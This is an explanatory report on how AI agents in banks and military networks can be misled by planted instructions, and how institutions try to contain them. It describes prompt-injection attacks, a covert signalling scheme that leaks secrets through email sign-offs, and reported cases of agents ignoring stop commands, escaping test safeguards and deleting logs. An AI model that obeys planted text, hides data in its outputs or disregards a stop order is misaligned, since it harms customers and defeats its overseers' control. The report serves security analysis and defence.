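In the example with an R of 0.5, the instruction works on 10% of the agents that read it. If the agents use many different models, some will resist and others won't, and the outbreak will usually be small. If they all use the same model with the same settings, the instruction may work on nearly all of them or on almost none. If there is a 10% chance that it works on all of them and a 90% chance that it works on none, the average R is still 0.5, but the actual R is either 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 or 0. A bank that looked only at the average would think it was safe. An attacker who tried ten unrelated versions of the instruction would have a 65% chance that at least one worked.

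Real agents fall between these extremes, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. A bank could reduce the risk by using several models, but then its staff would have to test and maintain all of them.

Running agents on different models also gives less protection if the agents share a skill. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, direct messages succeeded 31% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, but the malicious skill succeeded 87–91% of the time on four of the five models. If a publisher adds a harmful instruction to a skill that a bank already uses, every agent that installs the update gets the instruction directly from the marketplace, so limiting messages between agents would not slow its spread.

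## AI agents in banks

An AI agent can gain access to a bank's systems in three ways. A customer may give an agent the password to their account, the bank may run its own agents, or an employee may install one without permission, which was the concern behind the Chinese notices of March 2026. A thief could mislead any of these agents by planting a sentence in text the agent reads, but the size of the loss and who pays for it depend on how the agent gained access.

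| Kind of agent | What it can reach | Who bears a loss | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party agent, run by a customer or an outside company | One customer's accounts, including transfers | Mostly the customer, under the banks' terms | A login with the right password, sometimes with signs that software is using it |
| In-house agent, run by the bank | Whatever the bank connects, possibly many customers' records and payments | The bank | Every action, if the logs are complete and the agent can't alter them |
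| Unapproved agent, installed by an employee | Everything the employee can open | The bank | An unfamiliar program on an office computer, but little on a private phone |

### Agents that log in as the customer

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that soon topped the app download charts. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) mentions two competitors, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots, and reports that people use personal agents to cancel subscriptions and pay by credit card. Some customers also gave an agent their bank username and password.

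An agent with those credentials can do almost anything the customer can do on the bank's website, including reading old statements and sending money. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) warns that online access is separate from the signature rules on an account, so an agent may reach more than the customer expects, including accounts that it would have no authority to sign for.

Accounts differ on how well banks can spot customers' AI agents. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) argues that a bank's systems can't tell such an agent from the customer, because it has the same permissions and leaves no separate audit trail. But a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing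 customer accounts*. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week, a figure that excludes any agents it missed. Both accounts can be partly true, because banks may be able to recognize software by its network address or by how fast it fills in a form.

Even when a bank recognises an agent, it can't see the customer's conversation with the agent. A $5,000 transfer looks the same to the bank whether the customer asked for it, the agent misunderstood the customer, or the agent followed instructions in a thief's email.

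On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found AI agents operating in customer accounts. Some had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the customer, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*. These claims come from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The evidence that agents disobeyed customers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that customers shared passwords with them.

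### What US banks did in October and November 2026

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on 13 October that the bank would block outside agents. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them", he said (Business Today, *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*). Several competitors took similar positions within days. The table combines details from The National Law Review, Gulf News, The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

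| Institution | Position on outside agents | What customers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Connectors that read data such as balances |
| Citigroup | Forbids agents to log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through some connectors |
| Bank of America | Limits agents until it has settled who is liable for their payments | Connectors that read balances |
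| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | A read-only connection, still in development |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking agents from its platforms | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but may restrict particular tools | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

A connector is a company, such as Plaid, that fetches account data with the customer's consent and passes it to other apps. The agent gets the data but cannot send money or pay bills.

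JPMorgan's liability rule predates the October changes, although The National Law Review lists it among them. In the version of its agreement dated 18 March 2026, the bank already said it would treat an agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally". Customers were also responsible if an agent misread an instruction or exceeded its authority, and the bank warned that it would not automatically screen what agents did. *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that the terms JPMorgan changed on 27 October bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. The updated agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review.

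Wells Fargo allows AI agents but leaves the risk with the customer. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains that from 24 November, the bank may treat requests made through an agent as if they came directly from the customer. Realtid adds that customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it if the bank asks. JPMorgan's March agreement already required customers to keep and produce evidence of revocation, although Realtid repeats a trade-press claim that Wells Fargo seems to be the first bank to tie liability to such proof.

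Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway. The worry is realistic, because Summer Yue's copy of OpenClaw kept deleting her email after she told it to stop.

Citi updated its terms in November. Under them, customers bear the loss even if an outside tool leaks their credentials or is hacked, according to Realtid. The terms don't cover Citi's own AI tools, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* says customers face no extra liability for using them.

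Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that a bank's terms can't override federal consumer protection law. The main federal rule here is Regulation E, which caps a consumer's losses from an unauthorised electronic transfer, normally at $50 if the consumer promptly reports a stolen card or password. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The banks' terms on revocation resemble this exception.

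Regulation E was not written with AI agents in mind. It is uncertain how the exception applies when a thief's planted text steers the agent, because the customer gave the agent access but never gave the thief anything. The rule also covers only consumer accounts, so Nadia, who does the accounts at the furniture importer, would have to rely on the firm's contract with its bank and on commercial law.

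### The case for letting agents in

David Sacks, a technology investor, argued that most of the activity in the Axios report was customers sharing passwords so that agents could act for them. He wrote that this may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his proposal that banks support agents through connections that customers can limit and revoke, like the one American Express has with Muse. Sacks partly agrees with the banks, since he called read-only access a sensible interim step and wanted them to approach full access carefully.

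Another argument is that the data belong to the customer. In a joint press release by JPMorganChase and Plaid (2025), Plaid's chief operating officer, Eric Sager, said that consumers should have the right to access and share their own financial data. Plaid makes money from such sharing, but the US government took a similar view in October 2024, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties that the customer had authorised.

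Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The definition of a representative could decide whether an AI agent has any right to the data.

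The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let a licensed company start a payment from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If the customer disputes the payment, the bank normally refunds it first and can recover the money from the company if that company was at fault. An AI agent's developer could get such a licence or work through a company that has one. A planted instruction might still mislead the agent, but the bank would know which company had started the payment, and the law would determine who had to cover the loss.

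US banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could automatically move a customer's spare cash to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to The Paypers' summary of a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. That is an upper estimate, since many customers need the cash in their checking accounts. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more.

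The security argument may still be right, since JPMorgan can log what Smart Cash does and limit where it sends money, and it can't do either with Muse. But a bank concerned only with security would have good reason to build a safe connection for outside agents quickly, and JPMorgan has given no date for one. Schwab plans a connection that lets agents look up balances but not start transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

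Andrew Shikiar, head of the authentication standards body FIDO Alliance, thinks banks are right to limit agents until the agents can identify themselves. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), he describes a possible solution in which an agent would carry a signed digital credential showing who had authorised it, for which actions and within what limits. A bank could then refuse a $5,000 transfer from an agent whose credential allowed $200, but it would still accept a fraudulent payment of $150.

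Read-only access protects the customer's money better than their privacy. An agent that can read bank statements, open web pages and send messages still has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A thief could use it to learn where the customer banks, how much they have and whom they pay. Under JPMorgan's terms, the bank's privacy policies don't apply to the agent.

All of this concerns a fairly small group so far. PYMNTS found that 37% of "AI power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but these are by definition the keenest users. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted by Realtid, says most people don't even know what agents are.

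### An agent pays a bill

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in 2024. In one part of it, an agent manages a simulated bank account with 11 tools, including ones for reading files, listing transactions and sending money. One task is to pay a bill the user has saved as a text file. The agent has to open the file, find the amount and the account number, and make the transfer.

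In the attacked version, the same file also contains an instruction from an attacker, who might want the agent to send them money, redirect a regular payment or change the user's password. The banking part has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 combinations.

Ordinary code, rather than a person or language model, judges the result by comparing the simulated account before and after the run. It checks whether the right amount went to the right payee and, separately, whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The two checks can reveal that an agent paid the bill correctly but also paid the attacker, which would be the hardest failure for a customer to notice. AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and the attack success rate.

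In 2024, the standard attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded roughly half of the time against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. In Reflection's 2026 tests, some of them based on AgentDojo, attacks that used a fixed message almost never worked on the open models. This should give a bank little reassurance, because the same models failed in almost every scenario once Google DeepMind's attacker could keep changing its text. However, that attacker sought harmless actions, and a model might be more likely to refuse a request to send money.

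AgentDojo also leaves out much of what protects a real payment, such as a fraud check or a call to the customer. In another respect it understates the risk, because a thief doesn't need to plant an instruction if the agent will pay whatever account number the bill shows. An agent that paid a forged bill with the thief's account number on it would be doing exactly what the user asked. To catch the forgery, a person or a program has to compare the number with the one used in an earlier payment to the same supplier. Companies lost money to forged bills long before they had agents, but an agent may pay one without the brief check that an employee might have made.

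### Agents that banks run themselves

An in-house agent usually works with many customers' data, so misleading it could do more harm than misleading an agent that works in one customer's account. The New York bank BNY had two types of agent by June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. One checks payment instructions. The other finds weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to fix them and asks a human manager for approval. Some of these "digital employees" have company logins, but BNY doesn't give them broad access to company-wide information.

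A payment-checking agent has to read text from outside the bank, because the sender of a payment writes part of the instruction. If that text caused the agent to approve a false payment, the bank would have trouble blaming the customer, who had no say in its choice of agent. In lending, an applicant could plant a sentence in a bank statement or an employer's letter to influence the agent's assessment. In fraud review, a planted sentence could cause the agent to close a case. That may be particularly hard to detect, because the bank's records would show that the case had been reviewed.

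An in-house agent can also cause problems while doing its job. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) warns that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its goal and create a weakness that is hard to spot at the time. For example, an agent that needs a file for a loan decision might loosen the permissions on a folder and not restore them.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test's safeguards and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and at other organisations. Several large and mid-sized US banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, and some restricted their AI agents (Reuters, *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 23 November 2026).

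| Measure | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems; getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify the processes it started | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Giving agents fewer credentials, systems and permitted activities; isolating test environments | Two |
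| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Recording which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved | One |

The sources may overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. Reuters named none of the banks taking these steps, and some of the access controls existed before July. Three of the sources said banks had since tested, strengthened or extended these controls as needed. The sources also said no bank had been affected by such incidents, so the measures are precautions.

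In the case of the bill, restricting the agent's credentials would help more than limiting its working time. If an agent that checks payments cannot send them, a planted instruction can at worst get a false payment approved. A time limit would do little, because reading a file and sending a payment takes two tool calls. It is more useful against an agent that keeps searching for a way around an obstacle.

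Banks are also keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach. An agent with access to its own log could erase the evidence investigators need to work out which data and systems an incident affected. Investigators would also struggle if an agent used an employee's password, because its actions would be logged under the employee's name.

A kill switch works only if someone notices the problem in time, and using it also stops the agent's normal work. For example, disconnecting an agent that reviews all incoming loan applications stops the loans. One source told Reuters that banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. An agent may also have started other programs that keep running after it is disconnected, so banks want the switch to identify those as well.

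Testing before launch can't establish whether an agent is safe. Naresh Raheja, a former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. In Daly's article, Chris Dimitriadis of the auditors' association ISACA says auditors usually check single steps, such as whether a payment matches its approval, but with an agent they also need to test the whole sequence of actions. He recommends that companies reassess their controls whenever they update the model, connect a new tool, change the prompt or widen the agent's task.

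### Agents that staff install

An employee who installs OpenClaw on an office computer gives it the same access they have, without the limits a bank would set for its own agent. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* describes how staff can connect it to the company's Slack channels, ticketing system and cloud accounts that contain keys. If a customer's data leaks this way, the bank can hardly defend itself to the customer by saying that the employee broke a rule.

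Banks have long dealt with unapproved software, and one of their tools is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each computer for unusual behaviour. EDR can raise an alarm if a program suddenly opens sensitive system files or starts blocked software. It is less likely to react when an agent opens the customer files that its user opens every day. It may not monitor an agent on a private phone or a rented server at all, even if the employee has connected the agent to a work account.

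There are only rough estimates of how common this is. The security firm Token Security found OpenClaw or a variant on employees' devices at up to 22% of the organisations it monitors. An organisation counts even if only one employee has it, and the figure covers all industries, not just banks. In a survey by DeepL, which sells AI translation to companies, 65% of 1,500 financial professionals in Britain, France and Germany said that employees use unapproved AI tools to communicate with customers. This doesn't mean that 65% of employees do so, and many of the tools were probably chatbots or translators that can't act on their own. These findings support the modest conclusion that a ban alone won't keep every unapproved tool out of a bank.

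### What supervisors ask of banks

American regulators have privately welcomed the limits on outside agents, according to The Paypers. Officials also think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that supervisors in the US and Europe are examining banks' agents, their cybersecurity and their ability to recover from serious disruptions.

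Most of the published requirements are not specific to AI agents. In joint guidance from June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks that using an outside company does not reduce their responsibility. They expect a bank to examine a supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for the contract's end. This guidance suits an in-house agent built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but it fits Muse poorly because the customer chose Muse and the bank may have no contract with Meta.

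The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and report major incidents. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and they need a plan for leaving it. A model that a bank rents over the internet would normally fall under these rules.

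Singapore's central bank addressed AI agents directly in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Financial institutions would have to keep an inventory of where they use AI, assess the risk of each use, and match their testing, human oversight and monitoring to that risk. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in August 2024 to keep a person involved in decisions during the early stage of using generative AI with customers.

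These documents require banks to have a process for managing the risk, but none sets a maximum attack success rate. That is understandable, since the rate depends heavily on the attacker and the task. However, two banks could follow the guidance and still run agents that differ greatly in how easily a thief can mislead them.

### One model, many banks

Supervisors usually examine one bank at a time, but several banks may depend on the same model. BNY signed a multiyear agreement with OpenAI in early 2025, and JPMorgan's internal AI platform could also use OpenAI's models, according to PYMNTS. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the authorities of the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile.

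Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance per year that their agents fail badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about 1 in 730,000. If all 20 use one model and fail only when it fails, the chance that they all fail together is 1% a year. The average number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases, and each bank on its own looks equally safe, so a reviewer would have to look at all 20 together to see the difference.

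If an outage takes down a supplier's model, every bank that relies on it for fraud review has to switch to its backup at the same time. Many might turn to the same second supplier, which could be overloaded. A bank that falls back on its own staff avoids this problem, provided it still has enough people who know how to do the work.

Banks that use the same model would share its vulnerability to planted text, although differences in their prompts and access limits would stop some attacks that worked at other banks. A faulty update from the supplier could also affect all of them at once, unless each bank can stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

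Customers' agents create a similar problem outside the banks. Most people are slow to move their savings, and banks rely on that when they lend the money out. If millions of people used agents built on one model, those agents might all react to a rate change or a false rumour within minutes. A bank could then lose a large share of its deposits in an afternoon, even if each agent had followed its owner's instructions. This is unlikely for now under the limits of October 2026, since most large banks don't let outside agents move money.

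## AI agents in military and government networks

Soldiers and civil servants answer email and file documents much as bank staff do, so an agent can go wrong in the same ways. A leak can be harder to repair, though. A bank can refund a customer and issue a new account number, but once an enemy knows where a brigade is going, the army can't make that secret again. Governments therefore classify information by the harm its disclosure would do. Half a century before OpenClaw, researchers worked out rules for programs that handle classified information.

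### Levels and need-to-know

The United States has three levels of classified information. Disclosing Confidential information could damage national security, disclosing Secret information could damage it seriously, and disclosing Top Secret information could do exceptionally grave damage. Everything else is unclassified, but the government restricts access to some of it. This controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes certain technical drawings of military equipment. China's state secrets law also has three levels.

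A security clearance sets the highest classification level of information that a person may read. The person must also need the particular document for their work, a condition called need-to-know. An officer with a Secret clearance who plans fuel deliveries may read the secret fuel plan but not a secret report about an informant.

An agent can violate need-to-know rules without sending data outside the organization. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in four allied countries, mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. In a defence ministry, such a bot could tell a fuel planner who is meeting an informant's handler. Both officials have clearances, so checking clearances alone would not reveal the violation.

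### The Bell–LaPadula rules

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, two researchers at MITRE, wrote a mathematical model of these restrictions for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to be able to share a computer. The model has subjects, which are users and the programs acting for them, and objects, such as files and mailboxes. Each has a level L, for example 0 for unclassified, 1 for Confidential, 2 for Secret and 3 for Top Secret. Two rules govern what a subject s may do with an object o:

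- Read rule: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- Write rule: s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The read rule restates what a clearance means. The write rule looks odder because it stops a program working at Secret from writing an unclassified memo but lets an unclassified program add to a secret file. It guards against untrustworthy programs. The air force could trust a cleared officer to keep secrets, but hidden code in a program the officer ran might copy a secret file into a folder anyone could open. The write rule blocks that copy regardless of what the code does. A sentence planted in a document poses the same danger as hidden code if it misleads an agent.

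To enforce need-to-know, each level comes with a set of categories. To read a file, the reader must have a high enough level and every category attached to the file. If the fuel planner has (Secret, {fuel}) and the report on the informant has (Secret, {informants}), the planner can't open the report because it requires the "informants" category.

### An agent that has read a secret file

Suppose a supply officer's agent can open secret files and send unclassified email. The officer asks it to summarise a secret order for a battalion to leave the base on Thursday. Later, a catering firm emails to ask how many lunches to bring on Friday, and the officer tells the agent to reply. The agent answers that none are needed that Friday, which reveals information from the secret order in an unclassified email.

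The reply repeats nothing from the order, so a filter for secret phrases would let it through, but the caterer can now guess that the battalion will be gone.

Nobody can reliably tell from a finished sentence which parts of the agent's context influenced it. The safe assumption is that all of them did. If the context contains items c₁ to cₙ, then

L(output) = max(L(c₁), …, L(cₙ)).

One Secret file among a hundred unclassified emails raises the maximum to 2. Everything the agent writes from then on counts as Secret, and the caterer's mailbox is at level 0, so the write rule forbids the agent to email the caterer, even about something unrelated to the order.

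Even an email about lunch can leak private data. A planted instruction could tell the agent to end an email with "Thanks" if the answer to some question is yes and with "Regards" if it is no. Ten emails would carry ten answers and could distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one date in a period of almost three years.

The agent can return to unclassified work only if it starts again with an empty context. Even then, if it saved a note about Thursday to persistent memory, the memory file is also Secret, and so is every later session that loads it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. In the example, a check at half past eight would have correctly allowed the agent to send email, but by five past nine it should no longer have had that permission.

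Bell and LaPadula allowed exceptions for "trusted subjects", which can lower the classification level of information. An officer authorized to release information could read the agent's draft and send it. This works if the officer sees the connection between the lunches and the order, but a busy officer could easily miss it.

The rules also depend on correct labels. In a memo of 5 October 2026, the deputy head of the Pentagon, Steve Feinberg, wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an air force notice from August described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg ordered a pilot in which AI tools help to classify documents. If such a tool wrongly marks a secret file as unclassified, an agent can email its contents to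 a caterer without breaking either rule. An attacker might cause this mistake by planting a sentence in the document.

Finally, the Bell–LaPadula rules protect only confidentiality. They let an agent cleared to Secret read an unclassified web page, which can contain an outsider's instructions, and they let an unclassified agent write false entries into a secret file. In the mid-1970s Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, so that a trusted program may not read less trustworthy data. Biba's rule would keep out planted text, but an intelligence analyst's agent would be of little use if it couldn't read the foreign press.

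### Harmless facts that add up

Aggregation means combining separately harmless items into something harmful. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* says the amount of data that agents gather gives attackers a reason to target them, but the combined data can be secret even if nobody attacks. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives an example from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom. An army gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone then asks the system which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer effectively lists the army's weak points, although no single document contained that list.

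Lee's example is hypothetical, but the same problem has occurred without AI. In January 2018, an Australian student noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria, although each runner had shared only their own routes.

The formula for the level of an agent's output does not account for aggregation. If every item in the context is at level 0, the maximum is 0, even if the combination ought to be Secret. A few facts can be enough to identify a military unit. If an army has 512 units and each yes-or-no fact rules out half of those remaining, nine facts identify one unit, because 2^9 = 512. Real facts overlap and rarely split the candidates so evenly, so an outsider would usually need more.

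National information, meaning data that could harm a state, includes unclassified data that becomes harmful in combination. Analysts have always been able to combine such data by hand, but it took time and they had to know what they were looking for. An AI agent may do it as a side effect of answering an ordinary question.

### Relatives' phones

China reportedly extended its OpenClaw restrictions to military families, possibly because of aggregation. The claim that the restrictions covered families comes from one unnamed person. The reason is an inference, because the account in The Straits Times gives none.

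A soldier's wife may never have seen a secret document, but her phone can hold her husband's number, the numbers of other families from his unit, photos marked with times and places, and messages such as "back before the school holidays". An agent that manages her messages and calendar can read all of this. It may send some of it to the company that runs its model, or to an attacker who has planted an instruction in a parents' group chat.

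An outsider might learn from one phone where a soldier lives and when he goes away. Data from fifty phones in the same housing block might show that fifty soldiers have cancelled their leave for the same week, which suggests that the unit is going somewhere. The army can make soldiers leave their own phones outside the barracks, but that doesn't protect the information on the phones at home.

The Straits Times mentions that Beijing has warned about foreign actors targeting geospatial data (data tied to places), which fits this explanation. More ordinary explanations are also possible. A family's agent may share a home network with the soldier's computer, or a commander may have extended the staff rule to families as a precaution.

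### A foreign company's model

Under the write rule, sending an agent's context to an outside company's model counts as writing to that company's computers. If the context is Secret and the model runs on ordinary commercial servers, the agent breaks the rule before it uses any tool. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the provider has to decrypt the text to run the model on it.

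If the provider is foreign, another government may be able to compel it to hand over the text. A state could also worry about who maintains the machines. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems. Americans with security clearances supervised them, but many lacked the skill to judge the work. One supervisor said, "we really can't tell" whether it was malicious. The article doesn't cover AI models, but an official watching a foreign company's engineers update a model would have the same difficulty.

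An army can avoid sending data abroad by running a downloaded model on its own machines. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama, a model that Meta lets people download. Meta wouldn't see what users typed into such a copy. But an army would still have to trust a model that someone else trained, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

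The provider may also refuse certain uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic unless it lifted its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials were about to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models. The American military had this trouble with an American supplier, and a military that relied on a foreign one would be in an even weaker position.

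### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less protected networks. The Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet. Its networks for secret and top-secret material, SIPRNet and JWICS, are air-gapped, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

An air gap stops an agent from sending data directly to an outsider, such as by emailing a stranger or requesting a web address with secrets in it. The model has to run inside the network, so the context doesn't go to a commercial provider either. An attacker outside the network also can't see how the agent responds. In Google DeepMind's tests, the attacker used the agent's responses to improve its text. If the model is publicly available, though, the attacker could practise on a private copy.

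An air gap does not prevent breaches of need-to-know, because these happen between people inside the network. If an agent searches every file on a secret network for any user who asks, it can show people files they do not need for their work, even if no data leaves the network. In some ways the risk is greater than on an ordinary network, because the files are more sensitive and staff who trust the air gap may be less careful.

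Harmful text can still enter an isolated network in imported documents. Analysts need foreign newspapers, suppliers' manuals and captured files, which someone brings in on a disc or through a controlled transfer. A malware scan may miss a planted sentence. Malware can also get in. In 2008, a memory stick carried agent.btz into the US military's classified networks.

An air gap doesn't stop an agent from corrupting records. A planted sentence or a simple mistake could lead the agent to alter a stock figure in a secret ammunition database or delete a maintenance log. Isolation may also delay security fixes and new models, since someone has to carry each one across the gap, while attackers outside can use the newest models immediately.

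### Agents in the US military

The best-documented military deployment is GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to staff of the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026, the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok, and reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026).

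Agents became available on the platform in March 2026, when the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all staff could build their own without writing code, connect them to various data sources and share them with their teams. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had created 100,000 agents. This took fewer than five weeks, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The Department of War later put the number at hundreds of thousands within the platform's first six months. It is uncertain how many are still in use, since people can make an agent in minutes and forget about it.

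Many of the agents do staff work. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the most popular ones draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would need. Others describe images or analyse financial data. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

The agents run at what the Pentagon calls Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Aggregation matters most here because the individual documents are unclassified and the agents are meant to combine them. Sharing agents adds a need-to-know problem. If an officer connects an agent to a personnel folder and shares the agent with a team, the team may be able to ask about people whose files they couldn't open themselves. This depends on whether the agent uses its creator's access or that of the person asking, which is unclear from the launch announcement.

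Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon AI task force, said in November that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the developers. If a careful check of each report took five minutes, the second agent would still save more than 13 minutes, so the army would have time for human review in this case.

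Army Cyber Command is also building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an "agent workforce" to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quotes him as saying in October that humans were checking all of the agents' work and gradually deciding what the agents could do alone. The Army planned to fund agents that detect intruders on its networks and respond without waiting for a person.

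### Classified networks and China

Much less is public about agents on classified networks. When Google's agents arrived in March, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Bloomberg that they would start with unclassified work, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret" (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). In May the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* says these programmes are intended for Impact Levels 6 and 7. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) says it was unclear when the models would become available on those networks.

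The work that the Pentagon was moving off Anthropic in September shows that some AI was already running on classified systems. This AI may not have been agents with tools, since it could have been a model that only summarises documents. The Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. TechSpot notes that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny this. None of these accounts describes which files an agent on a classified network can open or how often one has made a mistake.

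The sources here contain nothing published by China's military that compares with the GenAI.mil figures, and ChatBIT was a research project whose use in the field is unproven. The clearest Chinese rule on secret data and OpenClaw comes from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose security checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, tells users never to store or process secret research data in OpenClaw or similar agents. That advice is for students and researchers, so inferring the army's own practice from it would be a stretch.

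### What the security agencies advise

American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

They compare a misled or hijacked agent to an insider threat, because it can use its legitimate access to steal data or switch off defences. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the employee had no right to delete. Their remedies include giving every agent its own identity, keeping agents in separate areas from which they can't alter the logs, and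 requiring a person's approval for risky steps.

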